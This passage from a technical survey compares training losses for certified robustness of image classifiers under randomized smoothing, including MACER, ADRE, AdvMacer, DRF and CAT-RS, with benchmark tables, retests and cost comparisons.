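Zhai and colleagues also measured ACR in their tests of MACER's parameters on CIFAR-10. Here k is the number of noisy copies, λ the weight of the hinge term, γ the point at which the hinge ends, and β the inverse temperature of the softmax:

| Change | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 16, λ = 12, γ = 8, β = 16) | 0.556 | 0.712 |
| k = 1 | 0.448 | 0.306 |
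| k = 2 | 0.519 | 0.589 |
| λ = 0 | 0.488 | 0.515 |
| λ = 4 | 0.540 | 0.726 |
| γ = 2 | 0.455 | 0.549 |
| γ = 12 | 0.534 | 0.712 |
| γ = 14 | 0.536 | 0.634 |
| γ = 16 | 0.534 | 0.695 |
| β = 1 | 0.513 | 0.696 |
| β = 64 | 0.517 | 0.579 |

The number of noisy copies matters most at the higher noise level. With a single copy at σ = 0.5, MACER's ACR is far below the 0.491 that Gaussian training achieves.

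The runs with λ = 0 have no hinge term, so they indicate how much of MACER's gain comes from including the certified radius in the loss. At σ = 0.25, MACER without the hinge has an ACR of 0.488, about halfway between Gaussian training (0.416) and full MACER (0.556). The extra noisy copies and longer schedule probably account for most of this improvement over Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5, they contribute only about a tenth of MACER's gain, and the hinge contributes the rest. Sun and colleagues later used four noisy copies per image in Gaussian training and obtained an ACR of 0.486 at σ = 0.25, almost the same as MACER without the hinge.

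At σ = 0.5, the values for large γ fall from 0.712 to 0.634 and then rise to 0.695. No property of the loss explains this dip, so it probably comes from chance differences between training runs. If so, single runs of MACER can vary by more than its lead of 0.017 over SmoothAdv.

### Lower scores in later tests

Later tests on CIFAR-10 all gave MACER a lower ACR than the original paper:

| Source | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
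|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues (2020) | 0.556 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
| Jeong and Shin (2020) | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.760 |

Jeong and Shin traced the first drop to the test images used. MACER's published code certifies 500 consecutive test images by default, while Jeong and Shin used all 10,000. Training could not explain the drop, because they certified the models that Zhai and colleagues released. Based on the shape of the curves, the standard error of an ACR measured on 500 images is roughly 0.016, 0.03 and 0.05 at the three noise levels. The drops of 0.025, 0.035 and 0.048 are therefore no larger than expected from a sample that small.

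The 150-epoch schedule does not explain the retest's results. It gave 0.712 at σ = 0.5, well above the retest's 0.691, so the match at σ = 0.25, where both gave 0.531, is a coincidence.

MACER scored lower on the full test set, but the other methods mostly scored higher, which would not be expected if the 500 images were simply easier than average. SmoothAdv rose from 0.538 to 0.544 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.709 to 0.717 at σ = 0.5, and Gaussian training improved at all three noise levels. Zhai and colleagues reused published numbers for these methods where they could, so the original comparison probably did not use the same images throughout.

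*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2023), which introduced the training method CAT-RS, lists the same MACER scores as Jeong and Shin, down to the accuracy at each radius. Its table repeats those results and is not a further test. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) and Sun and colleagues give slightly different values. Two tests of the same network on all 10,000 images would agree almost exactly, so these differences must come from retrained networks or different selections of images.

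On the full test set, MACER no longer beats the best SmoothAdv models at most noise levels. Jeong and Shin measured average certified radii of 0.544, 0.717 and 0.785 for SmoothAdv, higher than MACER's at all three noise levels. Sun and colleagues also found SmoothAdv ahead at all three, though by only 0.004 at σ = 0.5. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, MACER leads only at σ = 1.0, with 0.768 against 0.758.

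When Jeong and Shin retested MACER on MNIST, they obtained ACRs of 0.920, 1.594 and 1.570, slightly above the original values, but their Gaussian training scored much higher than it had in the MACER paper. At σ = 1.0, Gaussian training reached 1.620 and scored higher than MACER, as it did again when they repeated the training with five random seeds. At this noise level, MACER trained successfully only after they reduced λ from 16 to 6.

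### Complaints about cost

Zhai and colleagues had presented MACER as a fast method because they compared it with SmoothAdv. Later researchers compared it with cheaper methods. Jeong and Shin timed four methods on one graphics card at σ = 0.5:

| Method | Hours | Peak memory | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 4.6 | 2.9 GB | 0.525 |
| Consistency | 8.7 | 2.9 GB | 0.737 |
| MACER | 14.1 | 9.4 GB | 0.691 |
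| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 3.0 GB | 0.717 |

Here SmoothAdv, with two noisy copies per image, takes 1.6 times as long as MACER rather than four times. MACER's 14.1 hours are very unlikely to cover all 440 epochs, since Zhai and colleagues needed 21 hours for 150. With the full schedule, MACER would probably have been the slowest of the four methods. Jeong and Shin also objected that MACER and SmoothAdv each have four parameters to tune and that the results are sensitive to them.

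*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) reported that, on CIFAR-10, MACER took about 21 times as long as standard training and SmoothAdv about 46 times as long. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* measured 32.8 hours for MACER's 440 epochs and proposed a variant, AdvMacer, that trained four times faster and had a higher ACR. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacks against certified models, reported that MACER increased ACR by 10% to 20% but took more than ten times the resources to train.

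### From one paper's score to the usual one

Other methods outperformed MACER, but the metric it used, average certified radius (ACR), became standard. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers published from 2020 to 2024 at four leading conferences (ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI). They included only papers that proposed a general-purpose smoothing method and certified it with Cohen and colleagues' procedure. Nine of the 13 qualifying papers reported ACR.

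Ten of the 13 papers changed the base classifier's training or architecture and claimed the best results so far. Eight of these ten used ACR, and seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. The two that did not use ACR improved it at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that the seven papers, which include those that introduced MACER, Consistency and CAT-RS, based their claim on ACR alone. "Alone" may be too strong, since such papers usually report certified accuracies as well and may lead at several radii. But when certified accuracy curves cross, calling one method the best overall requires weighing some radii against others, and these papers used ACR to do that.

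Researchers also began to use ACR to choose which models to compare. For each noise level, Jeong and colleagues reported every baseline with the settings that gave it the highest ACR. Choosing settings this way can change the reported accuracy. When Jeong and Shin doubled the weight of the penalty in Consistency at σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.725 to 0.737 and accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 16.1% to 21.0%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 64.8% to 59.0%. They used the model with the larger weight in their comparison of training times.

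Jeong and colleagues extended ACR to corrupted images, averaging it over 15 types of corruption such as fog, blur and compression. SmoothAdv had a higher mean ACR than MACER on these images, 0.447 against 0.409, but MACER classified more of them correctly, 68.8% against 63.7%.

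## Other losses built on the certified radius (2020 to 2024)

Besides MACER's hinge, other losses published between 2020 and 2024 also aim for a larger certified radius. They use a simpler penalty at the clean input, apply MACER's two terms at an adversarially perturbed input, or omit the radius and change how far an attack may move each image. As for MACER, q_c is the softmax probability of class c averaged over noisy copies of the input, y is the correct label, and b is the wrong class with the largest average probability.

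### ADRE: a penalty on the strongest wrong class

One month after MACER, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, added a penalty to Gaussian training. They call it ADRE, for "adaptive radius enhancing". The loss for one input is

E[−ln F_y(x + ε)] + λ ln q_b(x).

The first term is the cross-entropy of Gaussian training. The second is a penalty that falls as q_b falls. If the smoothed classifier is right, b is the runner-up, and lowering q_b widens the gap that determines the radius. If it is wrong, b is its prediction, and lowering q_b makes the classifier less confident in its mistake. The penalty therefore applies to every input, while MACER's hinge applies only to correctly classified ones.

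Feng and colleagues also tried putting the radius directly into the loss by subtracting a multiple of the gap Φ⁻¹(largest average) − Φ⁻¹(second largest average). Training was unstable and could end in bad local minima. They point out that this gap does not depend on the correct label, so a network that is consistently and confidently wrong can have a low loss. MACER avoids this by measuring the gap from the correct class.

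ADRE's connection to the radius is looser than MACER's. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is at least √(2π), about 2.5, so the radius is at least 1.25σ(p_A − p_B). Reducing the runner-up's probability raises this bound, but the bound never exceeds 1.25σ, while CERTIFY can return radii up to 3.8σ.

The penalty also keeps pushing an input's radius up, however large it already is. In the two-class case used earlier for MACER, where all noisy copies give the correct class the same probability p, the penalty's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is λp. Easy inputs, where p is near 1, therefore get a gradient of almost λ, much larger than hard inputs get. Feng and colleagues kept λ small, at 0.1 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 to 0.1 on ImageNet.

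They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with eight noisy copies per image. To isolate its effect, they computed the cross-entropy on only one of the eight, as in Gaussian training. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the certified accuracies were:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 65% | 55% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 15% | 9% | 5% |
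| ADRE | 67% | 57% | 48% | 38% | 30% | 23% | 17% | 11% |

ADRE is better at every radius. Feng and colleagues did not report ACR, but the area under the curve is about 0.53 for the baseline and 0.64 for ADRE. MACER scored between 0.68 and 0.73 at this noise level, so ADRE achieved perhaps half to two thirds of MACER's improvement over the baseline. The effect of λ is unclear. At σ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 gave lower accuracy than both 0.1 and 0.3 at every radius from 0.75 up, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter as much as λ. At σ = 1.0, the penalty made little difference.

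On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 57%. Training used only one noisy copy per image, so the penalty added almost no computation. The 49% baseline matches the figure Cohen and colleagues published. If Feng and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gain may come from other changes in training, such as label smoothing.

ADRE also has an adversarial version. Its attack maximizes the whole penalized loss within a fixed distance of the input, so it searches for points that the smoothed classifier gets wrong or gets right by a small margin. The network then trains on noisy copies of those points. In the ADRE paper's plots, this version improved on SmoothAdv.

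### T-CERTIFY: a separate bound for the runner-up

CERTIFY uses the simpler form of the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which leaves out the runner-up's probability. ADRE's penalty encourages a classifier to split the remaining probability among several wrong classes, but this splitting doesn't increase the radius CERTIFY reports. For example, if σ = 1, the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2, CERTIFY's form gives a radius of 0.25, ignoring sampling error, while the form that includes the runner-up's probability gives 0.55.

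Feng and colleagues designed T-CERTIFY to use the second form. It divides the permitted error rate α into α′ for a lower bound on p_A and α − α′ for an upper bound on p_B. The upper bound is the smallest p for which

Σ P(Bin(N, p) ≤ n_j) ≤ α − α′, with the sum running over all labels j except the predicted one.

Here n_j is the number of noisy copies that received label j, and Bin(N, p) is a binomial count. Labels with few votes add almost nothing to the sum, so the bound is only slightly looser even with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. T-CERTIFY tries several values of α′ and returns the largest radius. One of those values reproduces CERTIFY, so T-CERTIFY's radius is never smaller than CERTIFY's on the same noisy copies.

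The proof of the guarantee has a gap because it treats α′ as fixed, although the algorithm chooses it after seeing the counts. Allowing for this choice raises the possible error rate from α to just under 2α, or from 0.1% to just under 0.2% at the usual setting. T-CERTIFY still abstains unless the lower bound on p_A is above one half. In the tests, its advantage grew with σ, as expected if more noise spreads the votes over more labels. Feng and colleagues used plain CERTIFY to compare training methods, so the accuracies above do not benefit from T-CERTIFY.

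### AdvMacer: MACER's loss at an adversarial point

*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* combined SmoothAdv's attack with MACER's loss. AdvMacer first searches within a distance d of the training image x for the point x̂ where the soft smoothed classifier gives the correct class the lowest probability. It then computes both MACER terms at x̂:

−ln q_y(x̂) + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ(x̂), 0) · 1[q_y(x̂) is the largest average].

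As in MACER, ξ is the gap Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_b). SmoothAdv only requires the network to classify x̂ correctly, while AdvMacer also requires a large radius at x̂.

The test measures the radius at x, not at x̂, so the method works only if the two radii are related. Moving the input changes the radius by at most the distance moved. For example, if x̂ lies 0.5 from x and has a radius of 0.8, every point within 0.8 of x̂ has the correct label. That region contains the ball of radius 0.3 around x, so the radius at x is at least 0.3.

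This guarantee is weak at the settings used. The search distance d was 1.0 at σ = 0.25 and 2.0 at σ = 0.5, which is 4σ in both cases, and the hinge also stops at a radius of 4σ. If the attack uses its full distance, even a radius of 4σ at x̂ guarantees nothing about x. The only exception is σ = 1.0, where d was 2σ, so a radius of 4σ at x̂ guarantees a radius of 2σ at x.

A better reason to expect a large radius at x is that the attack searches for the nearby point with the lowest q_y. The search area includes x, so a successful attack finds an x̂ with q_y(x̂) no higher than q_y(x). In the simpler form of the radius, σΦ⁻¹(q_y), the radius at x is then at least as large as the radius at x̂, so raising the radius at x̂ raises the lower bound on the radius at x.

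The argument fails when the smoothed classifier mislabels x̂. Suppose x̂ is again 0.5 from x but has a wrong label with a radius of 0.3. Then the radius at x can be at most 0.2, and enlarging the radius at x̂ would reduce this further. The last factor in the loss prevents this by switching the hinge off when x̂ is mislabeled. An image therefore gets no hinge term if the attack on it succeeds, even when the classifier labels the clean image correctly. MACER would have applied the hinge to that image.

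The tests on CIFAR-10 used the first 500 test images:

| Method | Epochs | Hours (σ = 0.25, 0.50, 1.00) | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 | ACR, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 150 | 15.5, 15.5, 8 | 0.541 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| MACER | 440 | 32.8 at each | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| AdvMacer | 150 | 15.5, 15.5, 8 | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |

AdvMacer trains four times faster than MACER at σ = 1.0 but only about twice as fast at the two lower noise levels. The saving at those levels comes from its shorter schedule, since an AdvMacer epoch takes longer than a MACER epoch (about 370 seconds against 270). At 270 seconds per epoch, MACER would have finished 150 epochs in 11 hours, and in its original test the shorter schedule had lowered its ACR by at most 0.025.

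The paper also reports that AdvMacer's ACR is up to 124% higher than MACER's after equal training time. This figure comes from σ = 1.0, where MACER's published settings leave the hinge term off until the learning rate drops. The comparison therefore probably includes time when MACER was not yet training on the radius.

AdvMacer's lead over SmoothAdv is small. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is at most two percentage points (ten images) higher at radii up to 1.25, and one or two points lower at 1.5 and 1.75. Combining three independently trained models of each kind reverses the order at this noise level, with an ACR of 0.777 for SmoothAdv and 0.772 for AdvMacer.

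On ImageNet, AdvMacer scored 0.537, 0.837 and 0.989 at the three noise levels, 2% to 5% higher than SmoothAdv's 0.519, 0.801 and 0.971. A retrained MACER scored only 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634. The MACER models of Zhai and colleagues had scored about as high as AdvMacer, so the retraining probably did not reproduce them, and SmoothAdv is the more informative comparison. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AdvMacer scored 2% to 4% higher than SmoothAdv.

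In the path-finding experiments, Ahmed found that training was unstable when a single update combined the adversarial reinforcement-learning loss and the hinge loss, because the two losses had very different scales.

### DRF: an attack with an average budget

SmoothAdv and AdvMacer let the attack move every image by up to the same distance. *DRF* (distributional robustness framework; Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2024) limits the average distance instead. With an average limit of 1.0, the attack may move one image by 0.4 and another by 1.6.

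The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst data distribution close to the real one. Closeness is measured by transport cost, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. Training minimizes the largest value of E[L(x′ + ε, y)] over all distributions of (x′, y) within transport cost d of P, where L is the training loss on a noisy copy, P is the data distribution and d is the budget.

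Nobody can search over all such distributions, but Wang and colleagues prove that the problem has an equivalent form that treats the images one at a time:

minimize over the weights and τ ≥ 0: τd + E[max over x′ of (E_ε[L(x′ + ε, y)] − τ‖x′ − x‖)].

The number τ is the penalty for each unit of distance the attack moves an image. The attack can move an image any distance, but moving it further improves the attack's objective only while the loss rises by more than τ per unit. SmoothAdv is the special case in which the penalty is infinite beyond a fixed distance, so every image has the same hard limit.

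One training step goes as follows:

1. Take several gradient steps from each image to increase the cross-entropy of the soft smoothed classifier minus τ times the distance.
2. Update the network on noisy copies of the resulting points.
3. Compare the average distance moved with d. Lower τ if the average is below the budget, and raise it if the average is above.

For L, Wang and colleagues use either SmoothAdv's cross-entropy or the same loss with Consistency's penalty added. Yang, Xiang and colleagues had already trained on a smoothed loss with a fixed penalty parameter in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), although Wang and colleagues say nobody had explored one in this setting. Yang and colleagues proved only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while Wang and colleagues proved an equality. Yang and colleagues' method classified 66.9% of CIFAR-10 images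 correctly under a known attack, compared with 48.7% for SmoothAdv, but its certified accuracy on MNIST was about the same as SmoothAdv's.

A bound on the worst-case average loss does not give a radius for any single input, so DRF still uses CERTIFY for certification. Neither p_A nor the radius appears in its loss. Wang and colleagues connect the loss to the radius through the confidence gap, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class on a noisy copy of the input. The base classifier labels a copy correctly exactly when the gap is positive, so p_A is the share of copies with a positive gap. The size of a positive gap does not affect the radius.

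On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, DRF shortened the long upper tail of SmoothAdv's gaps but spread out Consistency's gaps, which had been more concentrated. Wang and colleagues interpret both changes as a better balance between accuracy and robustness. Since the changes go in opposite directions, the gaps alone do not explain why ACR should rise in both cases.

The gains on the full MNIST test set are consistent but small:

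| Method | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 | ACR, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 0.920 | 1.598 | 1.593 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.932 | 1.688 | 1.776 |
| SmoothAdv with DRF | 0.933 | 1.693 | 1.788 |
| Consistency with attacks | 0.932 | 1.692 | 1.818 |
| Consistency with attacks and DRF | 0.933 | 1.697 | 1.824 |

At σ = 0.25, almost no improvement was possible because no certified radius can exceed about 0.95. At σ = 1.0, DRF raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy from 12.0% to 13.8% at radius 2.75 and lowered it from 95.7% to 95.6% at radius 0.

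The starting value of τ affected ACR more than adding DRF did. A higher starting value kept the attacked images closer to the originals, which raised accuracy at radius 0 and lowered ACR. In practice, the starting value trades off accuracy and robustness, much like the attack size in SmoothAdv. It would hardly matter if the updates always brought τ to the value that fits the budget. Wang and colleagues explain the drop in ACR by noting that newly correct inputs often have radii close to zero and so add little to the average.

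### What each loss optimizes, and where

| Loss | Term added to the cross-entropy | Point | Inputs that get the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | Hinge on the soft radius | Clean input | Correctly classified |
| ADRE | Logarithm of the largest wrong average | Clean input | All |
| AdvMacer | Hinge on the soft radius | Worst point found within a fixed distance | Correctly classified after the attack |
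| DRF | None, or Consistency's penalty | Worst point found at a price per unit of distance | All |

The two-class case allows a rough comparison of how strongly each loss acts on easy and hard inputs. Take σ = 0.25, λ = 12 for the hinge and λ = 0.1 for ADRE, and assume that an attack moves the input by σ and lowers the correct class's probability as far as smoothing permits. The gradients with respect to the correct class's logit, for three values of p at the clean input, are:

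| Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| ADRE | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| MACER | 0.90 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AdvMacer | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.6 |

Every method increases the gradient on the easiest input to at least nine times its value under Gaussian training, but increases the gradient on the hardest input by at most 10%. SmoothAdv does so without a radius term in its loss, because its attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.91, where the cross-entropy still has a usable gradient. DRF works the same way, with a distance that varies from image to image.

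AdvMacer differs from MACER most at p = 0.6, where the attack succeeds and turns the hinge off. An attack that can move images farther turns the hinge off for more inputs and makes AdvMacer more like SmoothAdv. This may be why AdvMacer led SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 by 0.013 and 0.007 at the two lower noise levels, where the attack could move an image by 4σ, but by 0.036 at σ = 1.0, where it could move an image by only 2σ. Each setting had only one trained model, so chance could also explain the difference.

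## Confidence-aware training: different losses for easy and hard inputs (2021 to 2023)

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the input only through p_A. A training method can estimate p_A from the few noisy copies it already processes, so it can estimate each input's robustness with almost no extra computation. Papers in this line of work call p_A the confidence of the smoothed classifier, and two methods from one research group, SmoothMix and CAT-RS, use its relationship to the radius.

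*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) looks for points near an input x where the smoothed classifier is overconfident in a wrong label. In a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.5, the most probable wrong label had an average probability of 24% on clean test images but 82% at attacked points up to 5.0 away. Such a point has a large certified radius of its own, which limits the radius at x because regions with different certified labels cannot overlap. SmoothMix takes a few gradient steps from x to an adversarial point, with no fixed limit on the distance, and picks a random point up to halfway along the line between them. At a fraction t of the way, the target label gives weight 1 − t to the smoothed prediction at x and weight t to a uniform distribution over all classes. SmoothMix adds the cross-entropy on noisy copies of this point to the Gaussian training loss, which trains the network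 to be less certain farther from x. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it reached an ACR of 0.737, but only when it also replaced x with a slightly attacked copy. Without that step it scored 0.715, below the 0.720 the paper lists for Consistency. Consistency with the heavier penalty had already reached 0.737, though with lower accuracy at radius 0.

### The case for asking less of hard inputs

CAT-RS, short for "confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing", followed in 2023. Jeong and colleagues start from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, in which making a classifier more robust at one input can reduce its accuracy at others. They argue that the ideal, a p_A close to 1 for every input, is unattainable because some images need a p_A well below 1 for the network to distinguish them from images of other classes. Gaussian training still pushes the network to label every noisy copy correctly.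 For those images, the network can do so only by memorizing the noise, which reduces its accuracy on new images.

Easy inputs have the opposite problem, because few of their noisy copies are hard to classify. An image with p_A = 0.999 has a radius of 3.1σ, and raising p_A to 0.9999 would increase this to 3.7σ. But over 150 epochs with four noisy copies each, the network trains on only 600 copies of the image. On average it mislabels fewer than one of them, and it learns little from the copies it labels correctly.

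Jeong and colleagues therefore aimed to lower the robustness requirement for hard inputs and keep it for easy ones. They state this aim in their introduction, so the preference for easy inputs was deliberate. Sun and colleagues later measured this preference in a trained CAT-RS model and found that gradients from easy inputs were about four times as large as those from hard ones.

### The bottom-K loss

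For each training image, CAT-RS draws M noisy copies (four by default) and computes the cross-entropy on each. It then keeps only the K smallest values:

L_low = (1/M) Σ CE_i, with the sum running over the K copies that have the smallest cross-entropy.

K is drawn from Bin(M, p_A), the distribution of the number of correctly labeled copies among M, so on average the loss covers as many copies as the network already labels correctly. It drops the copies with the highest loss, which the network usually mislabels.

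Suppose the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05 on four copies and labels the first two correctly. The cross-entropies are 0.05, 0.22, 1.20 and 3.00. Gaussian training would average these to 1.12, almost all of it from the two mislabeled copies. With p_A estimated at 0.5, K is most likely 2, which gives a loss of 0.07. The hardest copy counts only when K is 4, which has probability 1/16.

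A low p_A can mean that the image is hard under noise or that the network has not trained on it enough yet, and the count of correct labels cannot distinguish between the two. The second cause is common early in training, when an image with K = 0 would contribute nothing and the network might never learn it. CAT-RS therefore raises K to 1 whenever the draw gives 0, so that at least the easiest copy always counts. This was not enough on ImageNet, because with 1,000 classes an untrained network labels almost no copies correctly. For ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues replaced the estimate of p_A with the probability that a separately trained network gives the correct class.

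### The worst-case loss

For easy inputs, CAT-RS creates the difficult noise that random sampling rarely produces. Write δ_i for the noise in copy i. The second loss is

L_high = max over i, and over δ_i* within ε of δ_i, of KL(F(x + δ_i*), ŷ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's output probabilities are from a target ŷ. Starting from each noise vector, the attack takes four gradient steps to increase this divergence, staying within an L2 distance ε = 1.0 of the starting point. It then rescales the result to the mean and standard deviation of the original noise. The loss counts only the worst of the M attacked copies.

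CAT-RS attacks each noise vector separately, so it does not need soft smoothing, unlike SmoothAdv, which perturbs the image itself. The shift to each vector is small compared with the noise, which typically has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

The target ŷ is a soft label, which gives a probability for each class. Jeong and colleagues train a separate network with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 and run it on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. The probability for each class is the fraction of copies that the network assigns to it. With a hard label, the divergence would become cross-entropy, which keeps decreasing as the correct class's lead grows. A soft label sets a finite target, so the outputs on different noisy copies can converge to the same values. The penalty in Consistency had the same purpose.

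Computing soft labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 21 hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CERTIFY, although the same labels can be used for all noise levels. CAT-RS reportedly took 25.3 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 8.7 for Consistency and 33.3 for SmoothMix with four copies. Jeong and colleagues attribute the extra time over Consistency to the number of copies and the attack, so the 25.3 hours probably don't include computing the soft labels.

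### When the worst-case loss applies

The complete loss is

L_low + λ · 1[K = M] · L_high.

Jeong and colleagues apply the worst-case loss only when K equals M, meaning the bottom-K loss keeps all the copies. If K were drawn using the exact p_A, this would happen with probability p_A^M. With M = 4, the probability is 0.66 at p_A = 0.9 and 0.06 at p_A = 0.5.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate p_A from the same four copies, which makes the worst-case loss apply more often. If the network labels three of the four copies correctly, the estimate is 0.75, and K still comes out as 4 with probability 0.75⁴, or 0.32. Averaging over all possible counts gives the last column:

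| p_A | Average K | Worst-case loss applies (exact p_A) | Worst-case loss applies (estimated p_A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 96% | 97% |

CAT-RS and MACER both concentrate their robustness term on inputs that the classifier already classifies correctly. MACER never applies its hinge loss to a misclassified input, while CAT-RS applies its worst-case loss gradually less often as p_A falls. MACER keeps the full cross-entropy on hard inputs, but CAT-RS reduces it by dropping the most difficult noisy copies. The CAT-RS loss also has no explicit radius term and contains neither Φ⁻¹ nor σ, so the radius grows only because the network labels more noisy copies correctly.

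### Results on clean images

On the full CIFAR-10 test set, CAT-RS had the highest ACR of seven methods at all three noise levels. The table compares its certified accuracy with those of Gaussian training and SmoothMix:

| σ | Method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian training | 0.424 | 76.6% | 42.2% | 25.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 0.553 | 77.1% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
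| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Gaussian training | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 43.3% | 37.2% | 25.7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 1.00 | Gaussian training | 0.511 | 47.1% | 33.8% | 27.7% | 22.1% | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 0.773 | 45.1% | 37.5% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 23.4% | 12.1% |
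| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 34.3% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 14.2% |

At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix at every radius. Over five training runs at this noise level, tested on 2,000 images, its mean ACR was 0.753 (standard deviation 0.003), against 0.736 (0.006) for SmoothMix, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Five MACER runs had a standard deviation of 0.0045. At least at MACER's usual settings, then, variation between runs is much too small to explain the dip in Zhai and colleagues' tests of γ.

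Jeong and colleagues describe the improvement at σ = 1.0 as the clearest, with average certified radius rising from 0.773 for SmoothMix to 0.815. The best earlier method in the comparison was SmoothAdv, at 0.790, so the new method led by 0.025. SmoothAdv was slightly more accurate than the new method at radius 0, with 43.7%.

CAT-RS is 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points less accurate than Gaussian training at radius 0. These figures understate the difference, because the baseline used one noisy copy per image and CAT-RS used four. Sun and colleagues' four-copy version of Gaussian training had accuracies of 81.3%, 68.7% and 51.5% at the three noise levels, which are 5.0, 6.4 and 8.3 points higher than those of CAT-RS.

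On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, CAT-RS again had the highest ACR at all three noise levels, but at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 it had the lowest accuracy at radius 0 of the seven methods. At σ = 1.0, its accuracy was 73.8% at radius 0 and 31.7% at radius 2.5, compared with 79.0% and 17.5% for Gaussian training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its ACR at σ = 0.5 was 0.368, compared with 0.352 for SmoothMix and 0.259 for Gaussian training.

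For ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues tested only σ = 1.0, with two noisy copies and a one-step attack to save time. CAT-RS had an ACR of 1.071, followed by SmoothMix at 1.047 and SmoothAdv at 1.040, while Gaussian training scored 0.875. CAT-RS matched Gaussian training at radius 0 (44%) and radius 0.5 (38%) and certified more images at every larger radius, including 17% compared with 9% at radius 3.5. The test used 500 images, so the standard error of each ACR is roughly 0.07. The comparison between methods is more precise than that because they were all tested on the same images, but CAT-RS's lead of 0.024 over SmoothMix could still be due to chance.

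### Results on corrupted images

CAT-RS also beat SmoothAdv and MACER on CIFAR-10-C, a test set of corrupted images. At σ = 0.25 it had the highest mean ACR, 0.475, compared with 0.343 for Gaussian training. It also classified the most images correctly, 70.1%, and was the most accurate method on 11 of the 15 corruption types. MACER was more accurate on fog, contrast and motion blur.

Jeong and colleagues credit treating easy and hard inputs differently, since SmoothAdv also uses attacks in training but was no more accurate on these images than Gaussian training. But the sample is small. CIFAR-10-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the same test set, and they took 100 images from each. If they selected the same 100 each time, the result depends on 100 different photographs. CAT-RS correctly classified 76.8% of the images with added Gaussian noise, slightly more than its 76.3% on the full clean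 test set, which suggests that the selected images were a little easier than average. The 1.3-point lead over MACER is therefore uncertain.

### What each part of the loss contributes

To test the parts of CAT-RS separately, Jeong and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and certified 1,000 images:

| Loss | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2% | 3.7% |
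| Bottom-K loss only | 0.508 | 67.0% | 3.6% |
| Worst-case loss only, on all inputs | 0.685 | 55.2% | 20.7% |
| Gaussian training plus worst-case loss on all inputs | 0.694 | 62.4% | 17.6% |
| Bottom-K loss plus worst-case loss on all inputs | 0.706 | 59.7% | 18.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7% | 20.6% |

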